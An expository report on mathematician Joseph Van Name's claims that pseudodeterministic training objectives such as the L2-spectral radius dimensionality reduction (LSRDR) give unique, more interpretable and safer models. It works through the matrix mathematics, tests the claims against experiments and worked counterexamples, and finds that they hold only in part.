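# Joseph Van Name on pseudodeterministic training, interpretability and AI safety

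## What does Van Name claim, and what is an LSRDR?

In machine learning, pseudodeterministic training starts from random values but always or nearly always produces the same model. The training of neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots, is not usually pseudodeterministic. Joseph Van Name, a mathematician who posts on the forum LessWrong, thinks this matters for AI safety. Van Name wants machine learning to use objectives with a single outcome. Their main example is the L2-spectral radius dimensionality reduction (LSRDR), which approximates large matrices with small ones.

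Van Name argues that if training can end in only one model, that model depends only on the data, not on the random starting values. In his view, this makes the model easier to interpret, meaning that a person can more easily work out from its numbers what it does and why, and models that people can interpret are safer.

In *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, Van Name writes that the trained model will have "absolutely no information left over from the initialization". Van Name's claims about interpretability vary in strength. In one post Van Name states that "pseudodeterministic algorithms are inherently interpretable", but in another, with corrections dated 22 September 2024, writes only that it "seems like" fitness functions that behave this way are more interpretable than others. On safety, Van Name (2023) wrote in a self-introduction to the forum that summer,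 "I hope that LSRDRs and similar constructions can make our AI safer". Van Name goes further in an undated post, writing that pseudodeterminism "seems to be the best way to develop inherently interpretable and safe AI".

These claims need different kinds of support. If the endpoint is unique, it carries no trace of the starting point, almost by definition. Whether a particular objective has a unique endpoint has to be proved or tested by experiment. The claim that uniqueness helps anyone understand the model needs an argument, and the further claim about safety needs another. "Only on the data" is slightly too strong, because the model also depends on its designer's choices, such as the objective and the size of the model.

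Van Name came to this work from cryptography. They have a PhD in mathematics and created the cryptocurrency Circcash. Van Name (2020) describes Circcash in its code repository, *Circcash integration/staging tree*, as a fork of Bitcoin with a different mining algorithm, Hashspin, meant to speed up the development of reversible computing hardware (machines whose operations can run backwards without losing information). Miners of such a currency compete at a computation that has to be hard for everyone. A miner with a secret shortcut could end up adding all the blocks to the chain, as Van Name points out in a post about Bitcoin, so a new mining algorithm needs testing. Van Name devised LSRDRs to test the cryptographic functions behind Circcash. Among other targets, they applied LSRDRs to block ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scramble fixed-length blocks of data under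 a secret key.

A cipher with a fixed key shuffles the possible blocks, and a matrix of zeros and ones can represent any shuffle. A cipher with many keys can therefore be represented as a long list of very large matrices, one for each key. If a list of much smaller matrices approximates the large ones unusually well, the cipher plausibly has some structure that a good cipher should lack.

### Where training ends

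Training a model means searching for good values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A fitness function gives every setting of the parameters a score. (Engineers more often use a loss function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The usual search method is gradient ascent. The program starts with random parameter values, called the initialization. It then repeatedly computes the direction in which the score rises most steeply and takes a small step that way. It normally stops at a local maximum, a point that no small change improves. The global maximum, the point with the highest score of all, may be somewhere else.

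A model with a single parameter x and the fitness −(x² − 1)² has peaks at x = 1 and x = −1. A run that starts at 0.5 climbs to 1, and a run that starts at −0.5 climbs to −1, so the sign of the trained parameter depends on the initialization. This is harmless here because the two results are equal up to symmetry, meaning that they differ only by a change (swapping x for −x) that never affects the fitness. Adding 0.2x to the fitness keeps both peaks but raises the right one to about 0.2 and lowers the left one to about −0.2. A run that starts at −0.5 still climbs the left peak, so the initialization now determines how good the model is.

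Van Name uses "pseudodeterministic" in a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, the fitness function has exactly one local optimum, which is also the global optimum, so any run that converges must find it. In the loose sense, the algorithm "tends to return the same output" whatever its random start. An algorithm can meet the loose sense without the strict one, since the function may have poor local maxima that training almost never reaches. Repeated runs can test only the loose sense, and this report uses the word that way from here on. Van Name would also accept several local maxima if they all had the same score, since some symmetry will typically relate them.

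Principal component analysis, a standard statistical tool for more than a century, finds the directions in which data vary most, and its answer does not normally depend on where the computation begins. Suppose the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. One way to find the main direction is to repeatedly multiply a random vector by the covariance matrix, which here is diag(4,1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Five multiplications turn (0.6, 0.8) into (614.4, 0.8), which points almost exactly along the first axis. Starting from (−0.6, 0.8) leads to the same line, but pointing the opposite way. The method fails only if the first coordinate of the starting vector is exactly zero, which has zero probability for a random start. If both variances were 4, however, every direction would be equally good and the method would return the direction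 it started with, so whether the answer is unique depends on the data as well as the method.

### Where the word comes from

The term comes from the theory of randomized algorithms, which are programs that make random choices as they run. In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Gat and Goldwasser (2011) studied randomized search programs that, with high probability, return the same correct solution every time, and called them "Bellagio" algorithms. One of their examples is the search for a generator modulo a prime, a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders. There are usually many generators, and an ordinary random search returns the first it finds. For certain primes, Gat and Goldwasser gave an efficient algorithm that reliably returns the same one. This is useful when computers in different places need to generate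 the same cryptographic parameters.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012) chose the word "pseudodeterministic" in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms* because such algorithms do essentially the same job as deterministic ones. In their definition, every solvable input x has one canonical solution s(x), which the algorithm must return with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the run and taking the most common answer brings that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

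Goldreich and colleagues also prove that some tasks are easy for random search and impossible for any pseudodeterministic algorithm, and their proof bears directly on Van Name's first claim. The task in their proof is to take an n-bit input and produce a 2n-bit string that no program of 2n − 7 bits or fewer can print. Tossing 2n coins succeeds at least 99% of the time. But if an algorithm nearly always gave the same string for a given input, the algorithm and that input would together form a program that prints the string. This program would be only a constant number of bits longer than n, which is too short when n is large.

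The same reasoning applies to training. If training produces the same model every time, that model can contain no more information than the data and the training program, whereas an ordinary trained model can also carry any number of random bits from its initialization. So this part of Van Name's case can be stated precisely and is correct, though a description that is short in this sense may still be very hard to read.

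Van Name uses "pseudodeterministic" more loosely than the theorists do. The 2012 definition requires a canonical solution for every input, whereas Van Name reports what typically happens on the inputs they have tried. Goldreich (2025), in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms*, loosens the definition to allow a bounded number of canonical solutions for each input, which fairly describes an objective with a few local maxima.

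### How alike are two lists of matrices?

An LSRDR replaces a list of n×n matrices A₁, …, Aᵣ with an equally long list of smaller d×d matrices X₁, …, Xᵣ that resembles it as closely as possible. Van Name therefore needed a way to measure resemblance between matrices of different sizes.

The measure uses the spectral radius, written ρ, which is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips (or, with complex numbers, rotates in its own plane), and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it. The spectral radius gives the long-run growth rate when the matrix is applied repeatedly, which is not the same as the size of its entries. For example, a 2×2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 5 in the upper right corner has spectral radius 0, because applying it twice gives zero.

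The tensor product A ⊗ X combines two matrices of any sizes. It puts a copy of X in place of each entry of A, multiplied by that entry, so an n×n matrix and a d×d matrix give one with nd rows and nd columns. With a bar for the complex conjugate, which leaves real matrices alone, the similarity of the two lists is

ρ(ΣAⱼ⊗X̄ⱼ) / (ρ(ΣAⱼ⊗Āⱼ)^½ · ρ(ΣXⱼ⊗X̄ⱼ)^½).

Each sum runs over the whole list, so the formula compares A₁ with X₁, A₂ with X₂ and so on. Each of the two factors in the denominator measures one list by itself. In an August 2023 post, *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, Van Name calls such a factor the L2-spectral radius of the list.

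If all the matrices are 1×1, they are just numbers aⱼ and xⱼ, the tensor product is ordinary multiplication, and the formula reduces to |Σaⱼx̄ⱼ| divided by the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths. This is the absolute value of cosine similarity, the usual way of comparing two lists of numbers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps cosine similarity from exceeding 1, and a generalization of that inequality keeps Van Name's similarity between 0 and 1.

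Van Name often prefers a second form of the numerator. If we arrange the nd numbers on which ΣAⱼ⊗X̄ⱼ acts as an n×d matrix Y, the sum becomes the map Y ↦ A₁YX₁* + … + AᵣYXᵣ*, where the star means transpose and conjugate. When the two lists are the same, this map is a completely positive operator, which physicists use to describe how a quantum state can change.

Changing the basis of one list, by replacing every Xⱼ with CXⱼC⁻¹ for the same invertible matrix C, doesn't change the score. The big matrix in the numerator also undergoes a change of basis, which preserves its eigenvalues. Multiplying the whole list by a nonzero constant λ doesn't change the score either, because its effect cancels between numerator and denominator. Two lists that differ only by a change of basis and a constant factor therefore score 1 against each other. For lists of equal-sized complex matrices, the converse also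 holds if sums and products of the matrices in each list generate every matrix of that size.

For a sense of scale, Van Name tried the measure on random matrices. Two independent random lists of r matrices score about 1/√r. Keeping only the upper left m×m corner of each n×n matrix gives about √(m/n), and keeping a random share α of the entries and setting the rest to zero gives about √α. When m is half of n, the corner holds a quarter of the entries and scores about 0.71, while a random quarter scores about 0.5. A compact block evidently preserves more of a matrix's behavior than the same number of scattered entries.

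Two lists can each score 1 against a third on this measure and still be quite unlike each other. This happens when the third list contains both of them as separate diagonal blocks and their L2-spectral radii are equal. Van Name accepts this as a consequence of matrices having several dimensions, which lets one list resemble different parts of another.

### The LSRDR and its projection matrix

An LSRDR of A₁, …, Aᵣ is a list X₁, …, Xᵣ of d×d matrices, with d smaller than n, at which the similarity has a local maximum. The A's are fixed data, and the entries of the X's are parameters trained by gradient ascent. Because the factor containing only the A's is constant, Van Name omits it from the definition in the 2023 introduction, which doesn't change where the maxima are. The definition requires only a local maximum, so it doesn't guarantee that a given list has just one LSRDR.

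Van Name recommends LSRDRs partly because principal component analysis selects the top k directions even if they are unrelated. Van Name argues that an LSRDR instead finds "a prominent cluster of k closely related dimensions".

Training could in principle return any d×d matrices, but in Van Name's computer experiments the result usually has a much simpler form, Xⱼ = λRAⱼS, where the number λ, the d×n matrix R and the n×d matrix S are the same for every j. S maps a d-dimensional vector into the n-dimensional space, Aⱼ acts on it there, and R maps the result back to d dimensions. If a thousand 100×100 matrices are reduced to 10×10, the X's have 100,000 entries in total, while R and S have 2,000. The trained model is also linear, since each Xⱼ comes from multiplying Aⱼ by fixed matrices.

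The product P = SR is then usually a projection matrix, which means that P² = P, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For example, the matrix diag(1,0) is a projection that sets the second coordinate of a vector to zero. A projection can also be slanted, like the matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0).

P is useful for comparing two training runs because it doesn't depend on the choice of basis. The X's can never be unique, since changing their basis doesn't change the score. But a change of basis C turns R into CR and S into SC⁻¹, so P = SR stays the same, because SC⁻¹CR = SR. Two runs can therefore end with very different X's but the same P, in which case they are equal up to symmetry. When Van Name says that an LSRDR comes out the same every time, they mean the same up to this symmetry.

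### An example by hand

The smallest interesting case reduces two matrices, A₁ = diag(2,0) and A₂ = diag(0,1), to a single number each. So n = 2 and d = 1, and the parameters are x₁ and x₂. The overall scale does not matter, so we can set |x₁|² + |x₂|² = 1.

For the numerator, a tensor product with a single number is just multiplication by it, and the sum is diag(2x̄₁, x̄₂), with spectral radius max(2|x₁|, |x₂|). In the denominator, A₁⊗Ā₁ + A₂⊗Ā₂ is diag(4,0,0,1). Its spectral radius is 4, with square root 2, and the factor for the x's is 1. The similarity is therefore

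max(2|x₁|, |x₂|) / 2.

The pair (0.6, 0.8) scores max(1.2, 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The pair (1, 0) scores 1. No pair can score higher, so (1, 0) is a global maximum and therefore an LSRDR.

It also has the form that Van Name describes. Let R be the row (1, 0), S the same two numbers written as a column, and λ = ½. Then λRA₁S = 1 and λRA₂S = 0, and the projection matrix P = SR is diag(1,0). The reduction keeps the first coordinate, where the larger of the two matrices acts, and drops the second. The pair (−1, 0) also scores 1. For that pair, λ = −½ and R and S are the same, so P is again diag(1,0).

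## Does training reach the same result every time?

Training is pseudodeterministic in the strict sense if the fitness function has a single local maximum, and in the loose sense if repeated runs end in the same model up to symmetry. Some of Van Name's experiments show only that repeated runs end with the same fitness value, which is weaker than either.

Two training runs can produce different models with the same fitness. Van Name's argument about leftover randomness depends on the models being the same, but much of the evidence is only about their fitness.

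### What the experiments found

Van Name reports that training an ordinary LSRDR several times on the same matrices generally produces the same projection matrix P.

Training the X's can't single out one P if dr is much smaller than 2n. R and S then have far more entries between them (2·n·d) than the X's do (d²r), so many different P's go with the same X's. The two-matrix example has this problem. Replacing S by the column (1, 5) leaves x₁ and x₂ unchanged, but P now sends (a, b) to (a, 5a).

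Van Name also found a way to compute LSRDRs without gradients. It uses the function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and pulls nearby numbers towards them. Applying f twice takes 0.9 to 0.972 and then 0.998, and 0.1 to 0.028 and then 0.002. The eigenvalues of a projection matrix are all 0 or 1, so applying f repeatedly to a matrix that is almost a projection turns it into an exact one.

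The algorithm starts from a random projection P of rank d and two random n×n matrices, G and H. At an LSRDR, H is the dominant eigenvector of a map built from the A's and P, and G is the dominant eigenvector of that map's adjoint. Each round moves all three matrices a little closer to satisfying these equations, with a small number t setting the step size, and uses f to keep P close to a projection. P typically converges exponentially to a limit that doesn't depend on the random start but does depend on t and on how thoroughly each round applies f. With f taken to its limit, the result is typically the P that gradient ascent finds. The method usually gives a P even when dr is much smaller than 2n.

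A simpler, related algorithm works on any completely positive operator E. It repeatedly replaces P with P + t·E(P) and then applies f to the result. It isn't guaranteed to converge, but Van Name reports that it typically does, and to the same P each time. Agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than agreement between two runs of gradient ascent, because it can't be an artifact of gradient ascent.

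Van Name's most discussed experiment used a different objective. The data are pairs of vectors (x, y), and the model is a completely positive operator E whose Choi rank is capped. The Choi rank is the smallest number of terms AⱼXAⱼ* that sum to E(X). The fitness is the average of log(y*E(xx*)y) over the data, minus log‖E‖, which keeps the fitness from rising when E is scaled up. The fitness is higher for operators that turn each x into something pointing largely along its y.

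When a commenter asked about the setup, Van Name explained that they had generated random data points, given them weights and run gradient ascent from different starting points. If the runs always ended at the same maximum, Van Name presumed that there was only one, "even though I have no mathematical proof". The experiment directly supports the claim that runs give the same model, from which Van Name infers that there is a single maximum.

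Several other results concern fitness alone. In the August 2023 post on tensors (arrays of numbers with more than two indices), Van Name reports that two trained reductions of the same tensor usually, but not always, have equal fitness. Van Name concludes that the trained model contains no random information from the initialization, but this doesn't follow from equal fitness.

Van Name compared the models themselves for a different tensor method, which approximates a tensor by products of small matrices. The approximation was often, but not always, the same from run to run. Van Name counts this variation as an advantage because it shows which tensors the method shouldn't be used on. That seems a sensible use of repeated training, and it doesn't require most tensors to give the same result every time.

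### How much repeated runs can prove

If 1% of random starts led to a second maximum, the chance that 100 runs would all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It takes roughly 300 runs that all reach the same maximum to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of starts lead to a different one. Van Name's answer about the setup gives neither the number of runs nor the matrix sizes, so it is hard to say which rates the experiments rule out.

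Van Name argues that maxima that are hard to find are "irrelevant". This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what training will produce, since a maximum that one run in ten thousand reaches hardly matters for that purpose. But it supports only the claim about repeated runs, not the claim that only one maximum exists. Even many runs test only the data sets that someone has tried.

### Data chosen to cause trouble

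The same commenter asked whether Van Name had tried to construct data adversarially so that the objective had several maxima. The commenter worried that random examples might mostly behave well while some important subset did not.

Van Name said they had not tried this because they had higher priorities, chiefly making the models more capable. They were interested in the general problem of building an object with as many local optima as possible, but expected it to need evolutionary search or hill climbing rather than gradients. They also doubted that the resulting objects would look natural enough to teach them much.

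Van Name was "not at all worried" about this objective in any case, and cited a further experiment in which two copies of the model start from different operators and receive the same sequence of data points, one at a time, with the same step sizes. In these experiments, the copies approached each other even when neither settled down, whatever the data points were. Van Name also expected few maxima because the objective resembles linear regression, which has one optimum, and because it is simpler than other objectives of theirs that have few maxima.

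The most substantial part of the reply concerns convexity. The average of log(y*E(xx*)y) is a concave function of E, because each logarithm is taken of a quantity that is linear in E. All local maxima of a concave function have the same value if its domain is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The set of all quantum channels (completely positive operators that preserve the trace) is convex, so this proves that all local maxima over that set have the same fitness value, but not that they are the same channel.

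Van Name acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover the objective they trained. Operators of low Choi rank don't form a convex set, because mixing two of them can raise the rank. Operators of norm 1 don't form one either. At low rank, Van Name computed the second derivatives with respect to the matrices Aⱼ and found many positive and many negative values. Van Name argues that convexity still suggests a single maximum when the cap on the rank is high, and that if several maxima appeared, one could probably raise the cap until they merged.

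A small calculation, not one of Van Name's, shows both the problem and a solution. It uses two data pairs, (1, 0) with itself and (0, 1) with itself, and takes ‖E‖ to be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At Choi rank 1, the model is E(X) = AXA* for a single matrix A. Any A = diag(1, c), where c is a complex number of absolute value 1, reaches the highest possible fitness, −log 2, or about −0.69. Both diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) are examples.

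These models are equal up to symmetry, since changing c never affects the fitness on this data, but they can give different outputs on new inputs. The first leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, while the second turns it into (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Mixing the operators of diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) in equal parts gives an operator that keeps the diagonal of X and sets the other entries to zero. This operator has Choi rank 2 and fitness of about −0.35, and once the cap allows rank 2, it is the only local maximum, apart from scaling.

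Van Name's remedy works here, but the experiment in which two copies converge does not give the same result on this data at rank 1. If one copy starts at diag(1, 1), the other starts at diag(1, −1), and training alternates between the two data pairs in small steps, the copies remain mirror images and never converge. Two pairs are very little data for a 2×2 matrix, and a large random data set would normally determine c.

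### A second maximum for the LSRDR

The two-matrix example with A₁ = diag(2, 0) and A₂ = diag(0, 1) also has a second local maximum. Van Name doesn't discuss this case, but the calculation is short. With x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ, the similarity is

max(2|cos θ|, |sin θ|) / 2.

Near θ = 90°, |sin θ| is the larger of the two, so the similarity is |sin θ|/2. It peaks at 90°, where (x₁, x₂) = (0, 1) and the similarity is 1/2, half its value at the global maximum (1, 0).

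The two slopes meet where tan θ = 2, at about 63.4°. Between 0° and 90°, gradient ascent from any smaller angle climbs to (1, 0), and from any larger angle it climbs to (0, 1). The matching projection at (0, 1) is diag(0, 1), which keeps the coordinate that the better solution discards. A random real start ends at the worse maximum about 30% of the time, and a random complex start does so 20% of the time. Two independent real runs therefore agree only about 58% of the time.

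The simpler gradient-free method can also reach two different results, so getting the same result from both methods doesn't show that it is the only one. With E(X) = A₁XA₁* + A₂XA₂* and a small t, a random real projection of rank 1 moves to either diag(1, 0) or diag(0, 1), and the dividing angle again satisfies tan θ = 2.

The second maximum does not depend on the round numbers either. The similarity is about 0.447 at the dividing angles on either side of 90° and 0.5 in the middle. A small enough change to the entries of A₁ and A₂ changes these values only slightly, so the middle stays higher than both ends, and there is still a local maximum between them, far below the best value. The local maximum is therefore not unique for a whole region of inputs, and two matrices with random Gaussian entries have a positive probability of falling in that region.

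This refutes any claim that LSRDR training *always* has a unique result. But Van Name says "typically", and a region of positive size may still be a small part of the whole, especially for long lists of large matrices. One could also object that the example is too small to count, because Van Name doesn't expect a unique P when dr is less than 2n, and here dr = 2 and 2n = 4.

But the same construction works at any size. Let every Aⱼ consist of two separate d×d diagonal blocks, Bⱼ and Cⱼ. The numerator of the similarity is then the larger of two spectral radii, one comparing the X's with the B's and the other comparing them with the C's. The list of B's is a local maximum, and so is the list of C's, unless the B's are so large that comparing the C's with them gives a larger radius than comparing the C's with themselves. For random blocks with r = 100, whose similarity to each other is about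 0.1, this requires the B's to have roughly ten times the L2-spectral radius of the C's. If the B's and C's have equal L2-spectral radii, both maxima score a perfect 1, and repeated runs can produce two unrelated models with identical fitness. Data that combine two independent sources of structure could plausibly have this form.

In Van Name's discrete objectives, training chooses d of n coordinates and swaps them one at a time as long as the fitness rises. Van Name reports that this search is short and typically ends at the same choice, but also points out that finding the best choice is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. A short search that always ended at the global maximum would be such a method. Van Name accepts that the global maximum should be hard to find in some cases.

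### The failures that Van Name reports

When Van Name repeated the experiments on the log-likelihood objective, one setting, real numbers with Choi rank 1, did not give the same result every time. The fitness there contains the logarithm of |y·Ax|, which drops to minus infinity wherever y·Ax is zero. Because a real number can't change sign continuously without passing through 0, each data point creates a barrier that gradient ascent can't cross, but with complex numbers a path can go around 0. Van Name adds that even in the failing case, two runs had a high probability of giving the same model.

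Van Name has a partial fix for a multi-layer classifier that multiplies real matrices and uses the sign of the product as its yes-or-no answer. The walls divide the parameter space into pieces according to the sign the model gives each training example. The fitness function has many local maximum values overall, but typically at most one on each piece. Van Name therefore first runs a different optimization to find the piece where every sign matches its label, then maximizes the fitness inside it. The result is unique only if the first optimization finds that piece.

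For classifiers with more than two labels, Van Name trains one matrix for each label and picks the label whose matrix makes the input vector longest. The natural objective, which he calls the function "we really want to maximize", rewards the correct matrix for having a large share of the total length. Training with this objective typically gives different models on different runs. The result is typically unique if the designer adds a regularization term that rewards a long output from the correct matrix relative to the sizes of all the matrices. But the designer is then no longer optimizing the function they wanted, and has to choose how much weight to give the extra term.

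Van Name also finds pseudodeterminism harder to achieve with mini-batch training, which computes each update from a small random sample of the data. Engineers train nearly all large neural networks this way. Van Name suggests that each update might have to use all the training data instead.

The evidence for uniqueness is best for the simplest models. Van Name describes the property as robust for linear models but "increasingly fragile" for sophisticated ones, where it becomes "trivial to violate". They report multi-layer classifiers that have the property, but no transformers.

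### Equal fitness, different word embeddings

A word embedding assigns numbers to each word so that related words should get related numbers. Van Name's matrix product optimized (MPO) embedding gives each word a d×d matrix M. For a training text of n words, the fitness is ρ(M₁M₂⋯Mₙ)^(1/n), where ρ is the spectral radius and M₁ to Mₙ are the words' matrices in order. The exponent 1/n adjusts for the length of the text. To stop the matrices from simply growing, the sum of MM* over the vocabulary must equal the identity matrix.

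Van Name reports that the fitness after training often varies little or not at all between runs, and infers that trained embeddings "will not contain any/much random information" beyond what was in the training data. Equal fitness is more common with complex numbers or quaternions (a four-part extension of the complex numbers) than with real numbers, because with real numbers, places where the gradient is ill-behaved cut the parameter space into pieces. Real embeddings do about as well if their entries start out positive.

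Van Name also proved that for the simplest texts, in which n different words occur once each and n is at least d, the fitness can't exceed √(d/n). The spectral radius of a product of matrices is at most the product of their sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition on the vocabulary fixes the sum of the squared sizes at d, so the product of the sizes is largest when each size is √(d/n).

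The theorem also describes every embedding that reaches the bound. In such an embedding, each word r has a unit vector uᵣ, and its matrix is √(d/n)·uᵣuᵣ₊₁*, possibly times a number of absolute value 1, with u₁ following uₙ. The vectors u₁, …, uₙ form an equal-norm tight frame, which means that they have the same length and are spread so evenly that the sum of the matrices uᵣuᵣ* is a multiple of the identity. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other are an example.

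There can be many such frames. For d = 2 and n = 4, let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, and let u₃ and u₄ be the same pair rotated by an angle θ. The sum of the uᵣuᵣ* is twice the identity for every θ, so the four vectors form an equal-norm tight frame. Multiplying the word matrices in order gives ¼u₁u₁*, whose spectral radius is ¼. The fourth root of ¼ is √(2/4) ≈ 0.707, the highest possible value, so every angle gives a global maximum.

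The embeddings still differ. Word 1 has the matrix 0.707·u₁u₂* and word 3 has 0.707·u₃u₄*. If we treat each matrix as a list of four numbers, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between u₁ and u₃ times the cosine of the angle between u₂ and u₄, or cos²θ. The two words have the same matrix at θ = 0, a similarity of 0.5 at 45°, and a similarity of 0 at 90°. Any change of basis that preserves the condition on the vocabulary leaves these similarities unchanged, so the embeddings aren't equal up to symmetry.

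A run that starts close to one of these embeddings ends close to it, so the initialization partly determines how similar words 1 and 3 appear. A text that uses each word once contains almost no information about which words resemble each other, and a realistic text would constrain the matrices far more. But in the only case for which Van Name has a full proof, more than one model reaches the best fitness.

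## Does a unique result make a model easier to interpret?

When a LessWrong commenter asked what interpretability an LSRDR provides, Van Name called pseudodeterminism "a signal of interpretability" and gave three reasons: the model contains no random information beyond what was in the training data, so there is no extra randomness to explain; it inherits the symmetry of its data; and problems with exactly one solution are easier to prove theorems about. All three assume that training has a unique result, which the evidence supports best for the simplest models. Even if it does, it is not obvious that any of the three makes a model easier for a person to understand.

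### Random information

Suppose two people train the same neural network on the same data from different random starts, and the two resulting networks work differently inside. The difference can't come from the data. Someone who studies only one network may spend weeks explaining a feature that the other lacks.

Researchers unconnected to Van Name have the same complaint. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, lists the lack of a unique solution as something that makes deep models less transparent. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same output. Even a correct explanation then depends on which training run produced the model.

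The amount of random information in a trained model is a poor measure of how much harder it makes the model to interpret, though. Training can leave a layer of 100 interchangeable neurons in any of 100! orders, which amounts to about 525 bits of random information. A reader can ignore all of it, because the order affects nothing. In the earlier LSRDR example with two unrelated blocks of equal strength, there is only roughly one random bit, but it determines which of two unrelated models the reader has to explain.

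One objection is that anyone can make training repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" values. Training then produces the same network every time (on the same hardware and software), but that network is no easier to interpret. Van Name's wording covers this case, since they say that pseudodeterministic models lack extra "random or even pseudorandom information". A fixed seed still influences the model, and another seed would have produced a different one.

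That reply seems right, but it includes the concession that repeatability by itself doesn't help. It also shows that the relevant test is whether another seed would have produced a different model, not how many bits the seed adds. A 32-bit seed adds only about 32 bits to the shortest description of a trained network, yet it may have shaped every weight.

A unique optimum also keeps any randomness that was in the data. Van Name accepts that any random information in a trained LSRDR was already in the input. For example, a model trained on 1,000 patients partly reflects which 1,000 happened to be included.

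### Symmetry

Van Name's symmetry theorem is a special case of a short argument. Let F be a fitness function and g a transformation of the models that never changes the fitness, so that F(g(M)) = F(M) for every model M. Suppose M is the only model with the highest fitness. Then g(M) has the highest fitness too, so g(M) must equal M.

Van Name proves three versions for completely positive operators, using the log-likelihood objective from the experiments on uniqueness. That objective rewards an operator E for making y*E(xx*)y large, relative to E's norm, on the data pairs (x, y). The adjoint E* is the operator that we get by replacing every Aⱼ with Aⱼ*, and it satisfies

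y*E(xx*)y = x*E*(yy*)x.

So E* does as well on (y, x) as E does on (x, y). If the data contain every pair as often as its reverse, and E and E* have the same norm, then E and E* have equal fitness. If E is the unique maximum, then E = E*.

The version for complex conjugates works the same way. If conjugating all the data changes nothing, as when all the vectors are real, the best operator equals its own conjugate, so it sends real matrices to real matrices even though training allowed complex numbers. The third version combines the other two. If the data stay the same when we both reverse and conjugate every pair, the best operator equals its own transpose.

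The theorem's conclusion can fail when the best model is not unique. In the earlier example that paired each of two vectors with itself, the data are real and reversing the pairs changes nothing, so the data have both symmetries. The matrix diag(1, i) gives one of the best models of Choi rank 1. The conjugate and the adjoint of this model both come from diag(1, −i), which is a different operator, so the model has neither symmetry.

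The same argument explains why, as Van Name reports, the LSRDRs of real symmetric matrices give a symmetric projection P. Transposing every matrix in both lists doesn't change the similarity, because a matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues. So if the A's are symmetric, the transposed X's get the same score as the originals. Transposing the X's also transposes P, so if P is unique, it must be symmetric.

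This helps a reader, up to a point. In a symmetric 100×100 matrix, 5,050 of the 10,000 entries determine the rest, so one symmetry of this kind roughly halves what there is to learn. The same reduction would still leave about half a billion parameters to learn in a model with a billion.

The theorem also requires an exact symmetry, which real data seldom have unless someone builds it in, for instance by adding the reverse of every pair. Near-symmetry isn't enough, as an example from principal component analysis shows. If the data have variance 4.01 along the first axis, 4 along the second, and no correlation, swapping the axes hardly changes the data, but it sends the unique main direction from the first axis to the second, at right angles.

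When the variances are exactly equal, there is no unique main direction. The theorem shows why, since rotating everything by 90° leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but moves every line through the origin in the plane. Very symmetric data can therefore destroy the uniqueness that the argument depends on. Van Name ran into this with the Okubo algebra, an eight-dimensional algebra built from 3×3 matrices. In *spectra of lsrdrs of the okubo algebra*, Van Name writes that because the algebra has so much symmetry, "we lose some uniqueness of the LSRDR".

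### The models that Van Name has interpreted

Van Name's best evidence is a set of trained models that they have managed to describe. The clearest example comes from graphs, which here are sets of n points (vertices) with weighted links between them. For every ordered pair of vertices i and j, Van Name makes an n×n matrix whose only nonzero entry is the weight f(i, j), in row i and column j. The LSRDR of all these matrices typically has a diagonal projection P, with d ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the reduction picks out d of the n vertices.

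An LSRDR typically picks the set T with the largest value of ρ(A|T), where A is the matrix with entries |f(i, j)|² and A|T keeps only the rows and columns in T. In an unweighted graph, ρ(A|T) is the rate at which the number of walks inside T grows with each extra step, which is also why LSRDRs can help search for cliques (groups in which every pair of vertices is linked). If the entries of A are instead the probabilities of jumping from one state to another, the chance of staying inside T for k steps behaves roughly like ρ(A|T)ᵏ.

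Consider four vertices with the links 12, 13, 23 and 34, all of weight 1, and let d = 3. There are four possible choices.

| Vertices kept | Links among them | ρ(A\|T) | Ten-step walks inside | Similarity to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23 | 2 | 3,072 | 0.96 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 13, 34 | √2 | 96 | 0.81 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 23, 34 | √2 | 96 | 0.81 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.68 |

The triangle wins, and P is diag(1, 1, 1, 0). Anyone can see what this model does.

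Part of the result is easy to prove. When a reduction simply keeps the vertices in T, its similarity to the original list is √(ρ(A|T)/ρ(A)), so the best set to keep is the one with the largest ρ(A|T). Van Name has observed the rest on a computer, namely that training ends at a set of vertices, and usually at the best one.

Another case is a noisy quantum process, or channel, that takes n qubits (the two-state units of a quantum computer), chooses one at random and replaces its state with pure noise. Van Name writes the channel as a list of 4n matrices Aⱼ, each with 2ⁿ rows, and reduces each matrix to a single number xⱼ. After rescaling, the matrix Σx̄ⱼAⱼ has the eigenvalues 0, 1, …, n, with k appearing C(n, k) times, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three qubits, the eigenvalues 0, 1, 2 and 3 appear 1, 3, 3 and 1 times.

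When Van Name reduces the list to 2×2 matrices instead, the eigenvalues of the operator ΣAⱼ⊗X̄ⱼ are the integers from 0 to n + 1, after rescaling. The eigenvalue k appears 3·C(n−1, k) + C(n−1, k−2) times. For three qubits, the eigenvalues 0 to 4 appear 3, 6, 4, 2 and 1 times, respectively. Van Name found both patterns by experiment and had not proved them.

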